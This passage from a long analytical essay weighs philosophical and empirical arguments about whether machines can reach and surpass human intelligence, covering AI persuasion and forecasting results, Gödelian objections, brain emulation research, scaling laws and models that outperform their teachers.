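In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

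*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. This goes too far for persuasion, because their prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests. They had explained in advance that a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity didn't count because many people donate to charity anyway. A test with £1 counts even less. But it is hard to argue that people are near the limit of persuasion in general when an AI can change opinions by 50% more than some of the world's best debaters can.

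Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from making more arguments rather than better ones. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when it had to keep to human speed, and the number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. In Chalmers's terms, this is closer to a gain in speed than in intelligence. Roughly tripling the number of claims added about four points. If that pattern continued, another four points would take more than 110 claims, more than most people would want to read in a quarter of an hour. The limit would then be the reader's attention, and a more intelligent persuader couldn't do much about that except choose its claims better.

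### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction more directly, and the results changed quickly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that bots scored worse than professional forecasters in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with the widest gap in the last quarter. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still had its professionals ahead of AI but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from the same spring, reports that the company's superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in earlier tournaments, were ahead of AI on every type of question.

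By July the gap had apparently closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, according to Epoch AI. Because nobody knows the answers yet, no model can have learned them in training. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

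Both results call for caution. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the newest models with superforecasters who took part once, in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the time difference. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares the tournament results to exhibition matches. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives more weight to trading profits, such as those of a developer whose AI turned $35 into almost $2 million in seven months. But people hear about the most successful accounts and not about those that lost money.

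The best evidence for a nearby limit comes from a comparison with market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten this price after correction for the number of comparisons, and that 442 had done worse than somebody who simply copied it. An AI system and the typical superforecaster came closest. We would expect this result if the price already contained nearly everything that anyone could know, but also if a market is a very good crowd of forecasters and nobody has built anything clearly better yet. Correcting for 527 comparisons also makes a small advantage hard to detect.

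People have been wrong about limits on prediction before. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who had studied only the ordinary forecasters might easily have blamed their errors on the randomness of world events. AI systems may have room to improve in the same way. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they can do a week of its author's research in half an hour, and that one of them worked through election results in Amharic. It argues that they are not close to their ceiling, because some of their flaws, such as failing to read certain web pages, should be fairly easy to fix. Others, such as being too sure of their own reasoning, are expected to be harder to fix, though probably not impossible.

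AI systems are weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions a Forecasting Research Institute test in which earlier systems did much worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought that current systems were still behind the best people. Answering a question about cause and effect may also require an experiment that nobody can run, such as holding the same election twice to see what the other party would have done.

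Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held up so far, since AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters but not clearly surpassed them. If AI forecasting stays at this level for several years even as models otherwise improve, people were probably near the limit. Continued improvement at the past year's pace would mean the limit is higher. Even a firm limit on forecasting elections would matter little for machines that design machines, because an engineer who can't predict which of two designs will work better can build both and compare them.

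## Whether a machine can reproduce human intelligence

However much room there is above the human level, machines still have to reach that level, unless some less intelligent system can already improve itself. Chalmers argues that they can reach it because people could copy the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

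He uses "machine" to mean a system of parts that interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart or the liver appear to do. "Before long" again means within centuries. Each premise has well-known opponents. Refuting one of them would refute this argument but would not show that its conclusion is false, since machines might reach the human level some other way, for example by learning from human data.

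### Gödel's theorem against the brain as a machine

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly if F can't prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F. That contradicts G, so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent (never contradicts itself), it can't prove G, and G is true.

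Lucas's argument then takes four steps:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules is equivalent to some system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine can't produce G.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine can't. Since every machine has a sentence like G, no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

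Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new sentence that it can't prove.

Most critics reject step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection to a similar argument in 1960. A system equivalent to a human mathematician would be enormously complicated, and even experts misjudge whether much simpler systems are consistent. Gottlob Frege worked for years on his axioms for arithmetic, and the second volume of his book on them was already at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

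Lucas answered that anyone who claims to have a mechanical model of the mind must claim that it is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, and people don't believe everything. But people do contradict themselves without drawing all the absurd conclusions that follow. A machine could be built to reason in the same way.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude from this that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

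The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His most careful version goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is equivalent to F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads me to a falsehood. So F is sound.
3. If I add the supposition "I am F" to F, the resulting system, F*, is sound as well.
4. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F* is true. I have just worked this out from the supposition that I am F.
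5. But F* contains everything that I can work out from that supposition, and F* can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is step 2. A reasoner that is certain of its own soundness, and can reason about that certainty, ends up in a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. Penrose's argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that we can be certain of our own soundness, a much less surprising conclusion than the one he drew.

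Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that no computer can imitate. He thinks the brain uses an undiscovered process in quantum physics, and he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the necessary quantum states would collapse within about 10^−13 seconds, while a nerve signal takes around a thousandth of a second. Hameroff disputes the calculation.

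If Penrose is right about the physics, engineers might still exploit the same process that brains use, but the intelligence explosion would look rather different because ordinary data centres couldn't run human-level AI. Estimates of how many brains' worth of computing a gigawatt can power would also be useless.

In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, the logician Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers can never create anything above their own class of machine, so they can never produce AI++. Chalmers points out that a single class covers an enormous range of intelligence. If people are ordinary computers, so are mice, and so was Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of that range. If a machine of a higher class is physically possible, an ordinary computer might also build one by instructing equipment in the outside world.

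Chalmers takes most seriously the objection that the brain isn't a mechanism, because a nonphysical mind affects what it does. He is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in a way nobody could emulate. If it did, we would expect neuroscientists to find neurons firing without a physical cause. They haven't, but they haven't checked most neurons, and Chalmers doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

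### Skills that follow no rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) about the AI programs of his day, which stored facts as symbols and manipulated them with explicit rules. He argued that human skill doesn't work like this. A learner driver may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking and often can't say at what speed. Rules also need interpretation. How far to stay behind the car in front depends on the rain, the brakes and how erratically its driver behaves. A further rule about when each of these matters would need interpretation too, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a culture, which give them a sense of what matters in a situation.

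He and his brother Stuart later described an experiment with the chess master Julio Kaplan. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master, with five seconds for each move. The addition left him almost no attention for analysing the game, yet he more than held his own.

This is good evidence that experts don't consciously apply rules, but it doesn't show that their neurons obey no laws. When the driver changes gear, each neuron fires or stays silent because of its chemistry and the signals it receives. An emulation would imitate the neurons without containing any rule about gears, just as an artificial neural network that recognises cats doesn't contain a written definition of a cat. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he attacked, because their designers never managed to write down common sense. He later thought neural networks more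 promising, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised a related objection in the symposium, that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers replies that engineers can give an AI a robot body, or simulate the body and surroundings along with the brain. The simulation would take more computing but doesn't change the argument. Aleksander objects that designing a superhuman machine requires complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers answers that somebody could first copy a brain by brute force, then use the copy to work out the theory.

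### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith tried to rule out human-level AI altogether in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline, they argue as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
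3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human mind and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith's examples of complex systems include the weather, economies and living things. Such a system constantly exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings, the ways its parts affect each other change, and its past is not a representative sample of its future. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because the forces on the moon will be the same next year. But in a conversation, a remark's meaning depends on the speaker, the tone and what came before, and every remark changes the situation for the next one. They therefore thought that no machine could hold a real conversation.

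The second step sets too high a standard. It is far easier to build something that behaves like weather than to predict the weather. If meteorologists start two simulations from almost identical conditions, the simulations will differ completely after a few weeks, but both will still produce realistic storms. Similarly, an emulation of somebody's brain might order soup next Thursday when the original orders a sandwich. It would predict the original's behaviour poorly but be just as intelligent. Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour, so such an emulation would meet his standard.

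The first step is doubtful too. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human Go players without any model of a human player, and language models now hold long conversations although nobody has written down equations for conversation. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that a system trained on past text may fail when the future is different. But people also fail in unfamiliar situations, so we need to compare how often people and machines fail, which we can't learn from a general argument about complex systems.

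The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky makes a similar objection. According to Awret, he denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. An emulation probably doesn't need this much precision, because real brains tolerate a good deal of disturbance. A slight fever and two cups of coffee alter the chemistry of billions of neurons, but a person in that state can still do a crossword. Plotnitsky also suspects that the brain is too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers allows for that in his "seat-of-the-pants estimates", which give until the end of this century to simulate cells, their connections and their plasticity, another century for whatever else inside the neurons matters, and a third for the body and its environment.

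### Emulating worms and flies

Researchers are still a long way from emulating a human brain, and they haven't fully emulated a worm's. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from mere simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means. An emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. (For an intelligence explosion, a simulation would be enough, provided that it also coped with new situations.)

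Emulating a brain takes a recording of its activity, a map of its wiring and a computer model that combines the two. To make the map, called a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Almost forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues could report only models that reproduce specific behaviours. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it omits much of what determines each connection's effect. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons at once. In larval zebrafish they cover about 80% of the brain, usually too slowly to catch single nerve signals. No experiment has recorded over 90%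 of any animal's neurons at once. A later summary, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, still describes meeting a stricter threshold of 95% as plausible in the coming years for animals with fewer than a million neurons.

The adult fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished connectome of the whole brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a fly connectome to build a working model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge slowly leaks away, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes their paper's finding that switching on the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons accurately predicts which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. Another model predicts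 which neurons in a living fly's visual system respond to different sights, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. These results are impressive for models built largely from wiring, but The Transmitter also reports that most models so far have predicted simple functions that biologists already understood.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attached Shiu's model to a virtual body, and a co-founder presented the result as the first whole-brain emulation with a body and several behaviours. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), every 15 milliseconds the software converts events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and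 moves the body accordingly. Two of these neurons control steering, for example, and another controls forward speed.

Much of the simulated fly's apparent skill comes from outside the brain model. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and the model uses only a handful of them. Separate controllers, which programmers trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. Eon Systems chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The visual input is "somewhat 'decorative'", since it hardly influences what the fly does. The model also can't learn and doesn't simulate hunger.

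Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body. Her team trained an additional network to translate the worm's nerve signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk on six of them must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. Walking is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly, unless the real connectome does better than a random one or another species' under the same training. Shiu, who now works for Eon Systems, accepts that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

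In September 2026 a newly released connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord inspired many online videos, including one in which a virtual fly plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said the fly had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others.

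The new maps are more useful than the videos. Eon Systems' model leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which controls much of its movement. One connectome that includes the cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026, revealed a system of local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. With such a map, modellers could begin to replace the trained leg controllers with the fly's own circuits. If the simulated fly then walked, that would be stronger evidence that copying the circuits can reproduce the behaviour.

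### From flies to people

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in it and had fully checked 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is also a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections.

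Cost is a serious obstacle, but it is falling quickly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, or $100–300 a neuron for proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total cost at about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm map and about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a fall towards $1 a neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Images of a human brain would also fill at least two zettabytes, or 100 million hard disks of 20 terabytes each, though compression might reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

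Recording a brain's activity is harder than scanning its structure. Microscopes can take years to scan a dead brain, but activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive, and physical limits make it very difficult to record every neuron in a mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to large brains that they cannot record in full. Nobody knows whether such rules exist in a usable form, or how much detail an emulation needs. It may have to include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or particular proteins, and most connectomes contain little information about any of these.

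*State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Even if that estimate is a century too early, Chalmers's second premise would still hold, because he allowed centuries. However, most recent progress in AI has come from systems that don't copy any brain, which is evidence against emulation being the way people first build human-level AI.

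### Behaviour without understanding

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even a successful emulation of a brain wouldn't understand anything. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions to produce answers that convince people outside that he speaks the language. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet doesn't understand a word. Critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the instructions and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

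Searle also considered a program that imitates the neurons of a Chinese speaker one by one. He imagined water pipes in place of the neurons, with the man opening and closing valves in the right order. Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's signals but not whatever in the brain produces understanding. He often compared simulating a mind to simulating a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

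But some simulated things are as good as real ones. A simulated calculator adds real numbers correctly, and if a simulated engineer designs a faster chip, a factory can make it. AI research produces programs, designs and explanations, which are more like sums than like rain. This is why Chalmers can stipulate that only behaviour counts. If understanding affects what a system can do, a machine without it will fail at something that people can do, and the failure will show up in its behaviour. If understanding has no such effect, the machine can design its successors without it. The same argument applies to consciousness. According to Awret, Greenfield thinks consciousness is crucial for understanding and wisdom. If she is right, a machine without it will presumably give worse advice, and we can test for that.

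Ned Block's objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is more awkward, because it concerns intelligence itself. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Their machine finds one that matches the conversation so far and prints its next line. The machine would pass for an intelligent person, but Block argued that all the intelligence would be the programmers' and that the machine would have no more than a toaster has. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

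Nobody could build Block's machine. At about one bit per character, there are roughly 2^300, or 10^90, plausible English texts of 300 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that converses well for an hour therefore has to work out most of its answers. But the problem does occur on a smaller scale, as when a program that has memorised the answers to a published exam scores well on it and fails the next one. This is a good reason to define behaviour, as Chalmers does, to include what a system *would* do in situations that haven't come up. In any case, Block's objection doesn't apply to a brain emulation, since it copies the process as well as the answers.

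Chalmers also believes that a system with the same outputs and internal computational structure as a brain would have the important internal aspects of a mind, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on this belief.

### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers has a second argument for the equivalence premise that does not depend on brain emulation being possible. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence too, and much faster.

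Repeating the whole of evolution on a computer is not feasible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP a second. Even the lower figure would require about seven billion gigawatt data centres full of H100s, or more than 30 million if chips reached the estimated efficiency limit of silicon. The argument therefore works only if there is a shortcut. There ought to be one, since most of evolution's time went on things like digestion and resistance to disease, but nobody can say in advance how much computation it would save.

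A subtler objection is that evolution may have been very lucky. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion. Even then, everyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve would live on one of those planets, so we can learn very little about the odds from the fact that it evolved here. Shulman and Bostrom examined this problem in the symposium. Part of their answer is that considerable intelligence also evolved in animals only distantly related to us, such as octopuses. We would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid, so their intelligence is evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily, but only up to the level of an octopus. The step from there to human intelligence may still have needed a great deal of luck.

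The other part is the self-indication assumption, a principle that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. On the first, a single planet produces intelligent beings, and on the second, a thousand equally populated planets do. The principle makes the second hypothesis a thousand times more probable than the first, simply because we exist. Many philosophers find this too easy a way to learn about distant planets. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the principle, but because of these doubts he treats the evolutionary argument as secondary to emulation.

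The history of AI is another reason for caution. In 2010 Chalmers noted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and he quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis's remark that a year in artificial intelligence "is enough to make one believe in God". He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

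### Why a perfect copy may lead nowhere

Someone could copy an average brain without understanding how it thinks, and the result would be an average thinker. Similarly, a monk who knows no Greek can copy a Greek manuscript. Better light and sharper pens can help him make a perfect copy, but to write a better book than the original, he would have to learn Greek. In Chalmers's terms, brain emulation would establish the equivalence premise, but it is not in itself an extendible method, so it would not directly support the extension premise.

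An emulation would still help, because its owners could run it faster or run thousands of copies of the best available researcher. On Chalmers's definition, speed and numbers don't make the individual copies more intelligent, but they might hasten the discovery of something that does. Researchers could also do experiments that are impossible with people, such as saving a copy, enlarging one region of its cortex, testing it, and restoring the original if it got worse. The copy wouldn't have to fit inside a skull, so it would avoid some of the limits that Hofman described. Most changes to a working brain would probably do harm, since evolution has already made many of the easy improvements, but trial and error needs only an occasional success. Many people would consider such experiments deeply wrong if the emulations were conscious.

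These possibilities make it unlikely that machine intelligence would stop at human-level emulation. But anything better might not follow soon, because researchers might have to understand intelligence first, and a copied brain that is as hard to understand as the original may not help them much. Emulating an exceptional brain of the kind Hsu considers possible would avoid this problem, but someone would have to grow such a brain first.

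Chalmers expects the other routes, including direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, to be extendible. Awret reports that McDermott disagreed about both software and hardware, and thinks hardware breakthroughs are too unpredictable for anyone to count on the next one. Chalmers replies that the extension premise requires very little. A method that produces AI as intelligent as the average person only has to be extended until it produces AI somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent person, even if it can go little further. This seems a modest demand for a method that has already got from nothing to the human level, unless it got there by imitating people.

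## Whether learning from people holds machines to the human level

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn to imitate people by predicting text from books, websites and other human sources. Only later do developers train them to answer questions or write programs. A machine that learns by imitation might never become as good as its sources, in which case the method could not reproduce human intelligence. It might also match its sources but never surpass them. The equivalence premise would then be true, but the method would not be extendible in Chalmers's sense, and the extension premise would need other support.

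### Predicting what people write

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A training program then calculates the model's error, or loss, as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. The program then changes the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. After the program has done this for trillions of tokens, engineers call the result a base model.

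Language models develop abilities because those abilities help them predict text. To predict the next word after "The capital of Peru is", a model has to store a fact, and to predict the next line of a proof, it helps to follow the proof. But the model is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true or clever. A perfect predictor continuing a weak student's homework would make the student's mistakes.

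Larger models that read more text predict better, and the improvement is remarkably regular. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results of more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making the model and its training data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and reduces the loss to 1.81. The last two terms can shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E, the irreducible term, does not change.

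This floor, E, comes from the unpredictability of the text, much like the irreducible error in forecasting, and is not a limit on ability. A model can be highly intelligent and still fail to guess the digits that follow "My phone number is".

The average loss also tells us little about most of what we would like to know. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on solving a hard problem, and a model's probability for these tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The model has gone from bad to good at hard problems, but its average loss has fallen by only ln 9 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002.

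Predicting text can even require more ability than writing it. Someone who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" may have started by multiplying the two primes, but a model that has read only "8,051 =" has to find the factors. Yudkowsky argued from cases like this in 2023 that nothing in the training task limits a model to the human level. He seems right about the task, but whether a model learns to find the factors is less certain, because a reduction of 0.002 is also a very weak training signal, and getting better at predicting ordinary prose usually brings a larger reduction.

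Text could also run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. If Hoffmann's formula still holds at that size, the term for data would fall to about 0.04, so a sufficiently large model could learn nearly everything predictable in human text before the supply ran out.

### An attempted proof that learning from people must fail

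In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no machine can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has records of what people do in all kinds of situations, without errors or bias, and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable program exists. The program only has to imitate people slightly better than chance, and the search for it only has to succeed now and then.

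Formally, Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows from a distribution 𝒟 of situations and behaviours, has room for a program of length K, and must find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in s. If people might show two of ten possible behaviours, the chance level |B_s|/|B| is 20%. The margin ε(n) and the probability that the search succeeds may both shrink as situations get more complex, but neither may shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

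According to the "Ingenia theorem", this problem is intractable. The proof starts from an artificial problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, there are example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, it could be run on the examples and the resulting program tested on new ones. If that program beat the coin, the first case would be true. But on the usual assumption that thousands of related problems are hard, no fast method can solve Hirahara's problem, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

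Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that present AI systems are "decoys" that must differ from people in an enormous number of situations, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. They apply this to language, perception and reasoning as well as to human intelligence as a whole. They think real engineers have an even harder task than Dr. Ingenia, who works under very favourable conditions.

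In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They use 𝒟 for human behaviour when they describe the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. Such distributions include the output of ciphers, which nobody expects a machine to learn. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which leaves open whether some method can learn how people behave.

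Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet" throughout the proof wouldn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that machines can't learn to classify these photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would also show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Real behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves and writers mostly follow grammar, so a learning method that expects such patterns may succeed where a blind search would fail. Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out ciphers by hand, which would make some human behaviour unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work. Learning becomes easier if the records include the intermediate steps. If the records leave out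 a secret key, failing to predict the result is uninteresting, because nobody could predict it.

This seems a decisive objection to the theorem as a claim about people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, and he thinks that proving it infeasible would first require a mathematical definition of "human-like". The definition hardly matters for an intelligence explosion, because a machine that designs better machines may behave quite unlike a person, just as chess programs choose moves no human would consider.

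### Learners that surpass their teachers

A model can become better than anyone it learned from if its teachers make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that if a model chooses each move as often as its teachers do, its expected result is the average of theirs, so at least one teacher does as well or better. But engineers can make the model pick its most probable move nearly every time by lowering a setting called the temperature.

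Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. Suppose three players each blunder in a third of all positions, and no two blunder in the same position. Someone who copies a player at random blunders a third of the time, while someone who always plays the move most of them favour never blunders.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with models that learned chess only from written records of games on Lichess, without seeing a board or being told the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1,000, another from players up to 1,300, and a third from players up to 1,500. At a very low temperature, the first two played at about 1,500, well above the best players they learned from. The third did not surpass the players it learned from.

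The low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move for the model that learned from the weakest players. Much of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where a weak player is most likely to blunder. The share of moves that a strong chess program rated best rose from 23% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to the smaller variation they found in stronger players' moves, which leaves fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2,000. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that every player makes. Zhang and colleagues also say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert.

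Teachers can also differ in what they know. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can surpass all its teachers if each is an expert in one area and guesses in the others, as long as the test covers more than one area. A doctor, a tax lawyer and a chemist each know things the others don't, and a model that reads what all of them write can learn from each. So if human text limits a model at all, the limit is closer to the level of a whole community than to that of any single person. That might be enough for an AI+, but an AI++ would presumably have to make discoveries that the community hasn't.

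AlphaGo Zero, the program that surpassed human Go players after three days, learned without human teachers. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in 2017. The program began with random moves and played millions of games against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. This search usually found better moves than the network had first suggested, so the team trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner of each game. The better network improved the next search, which produced better moves for the network to learn from.

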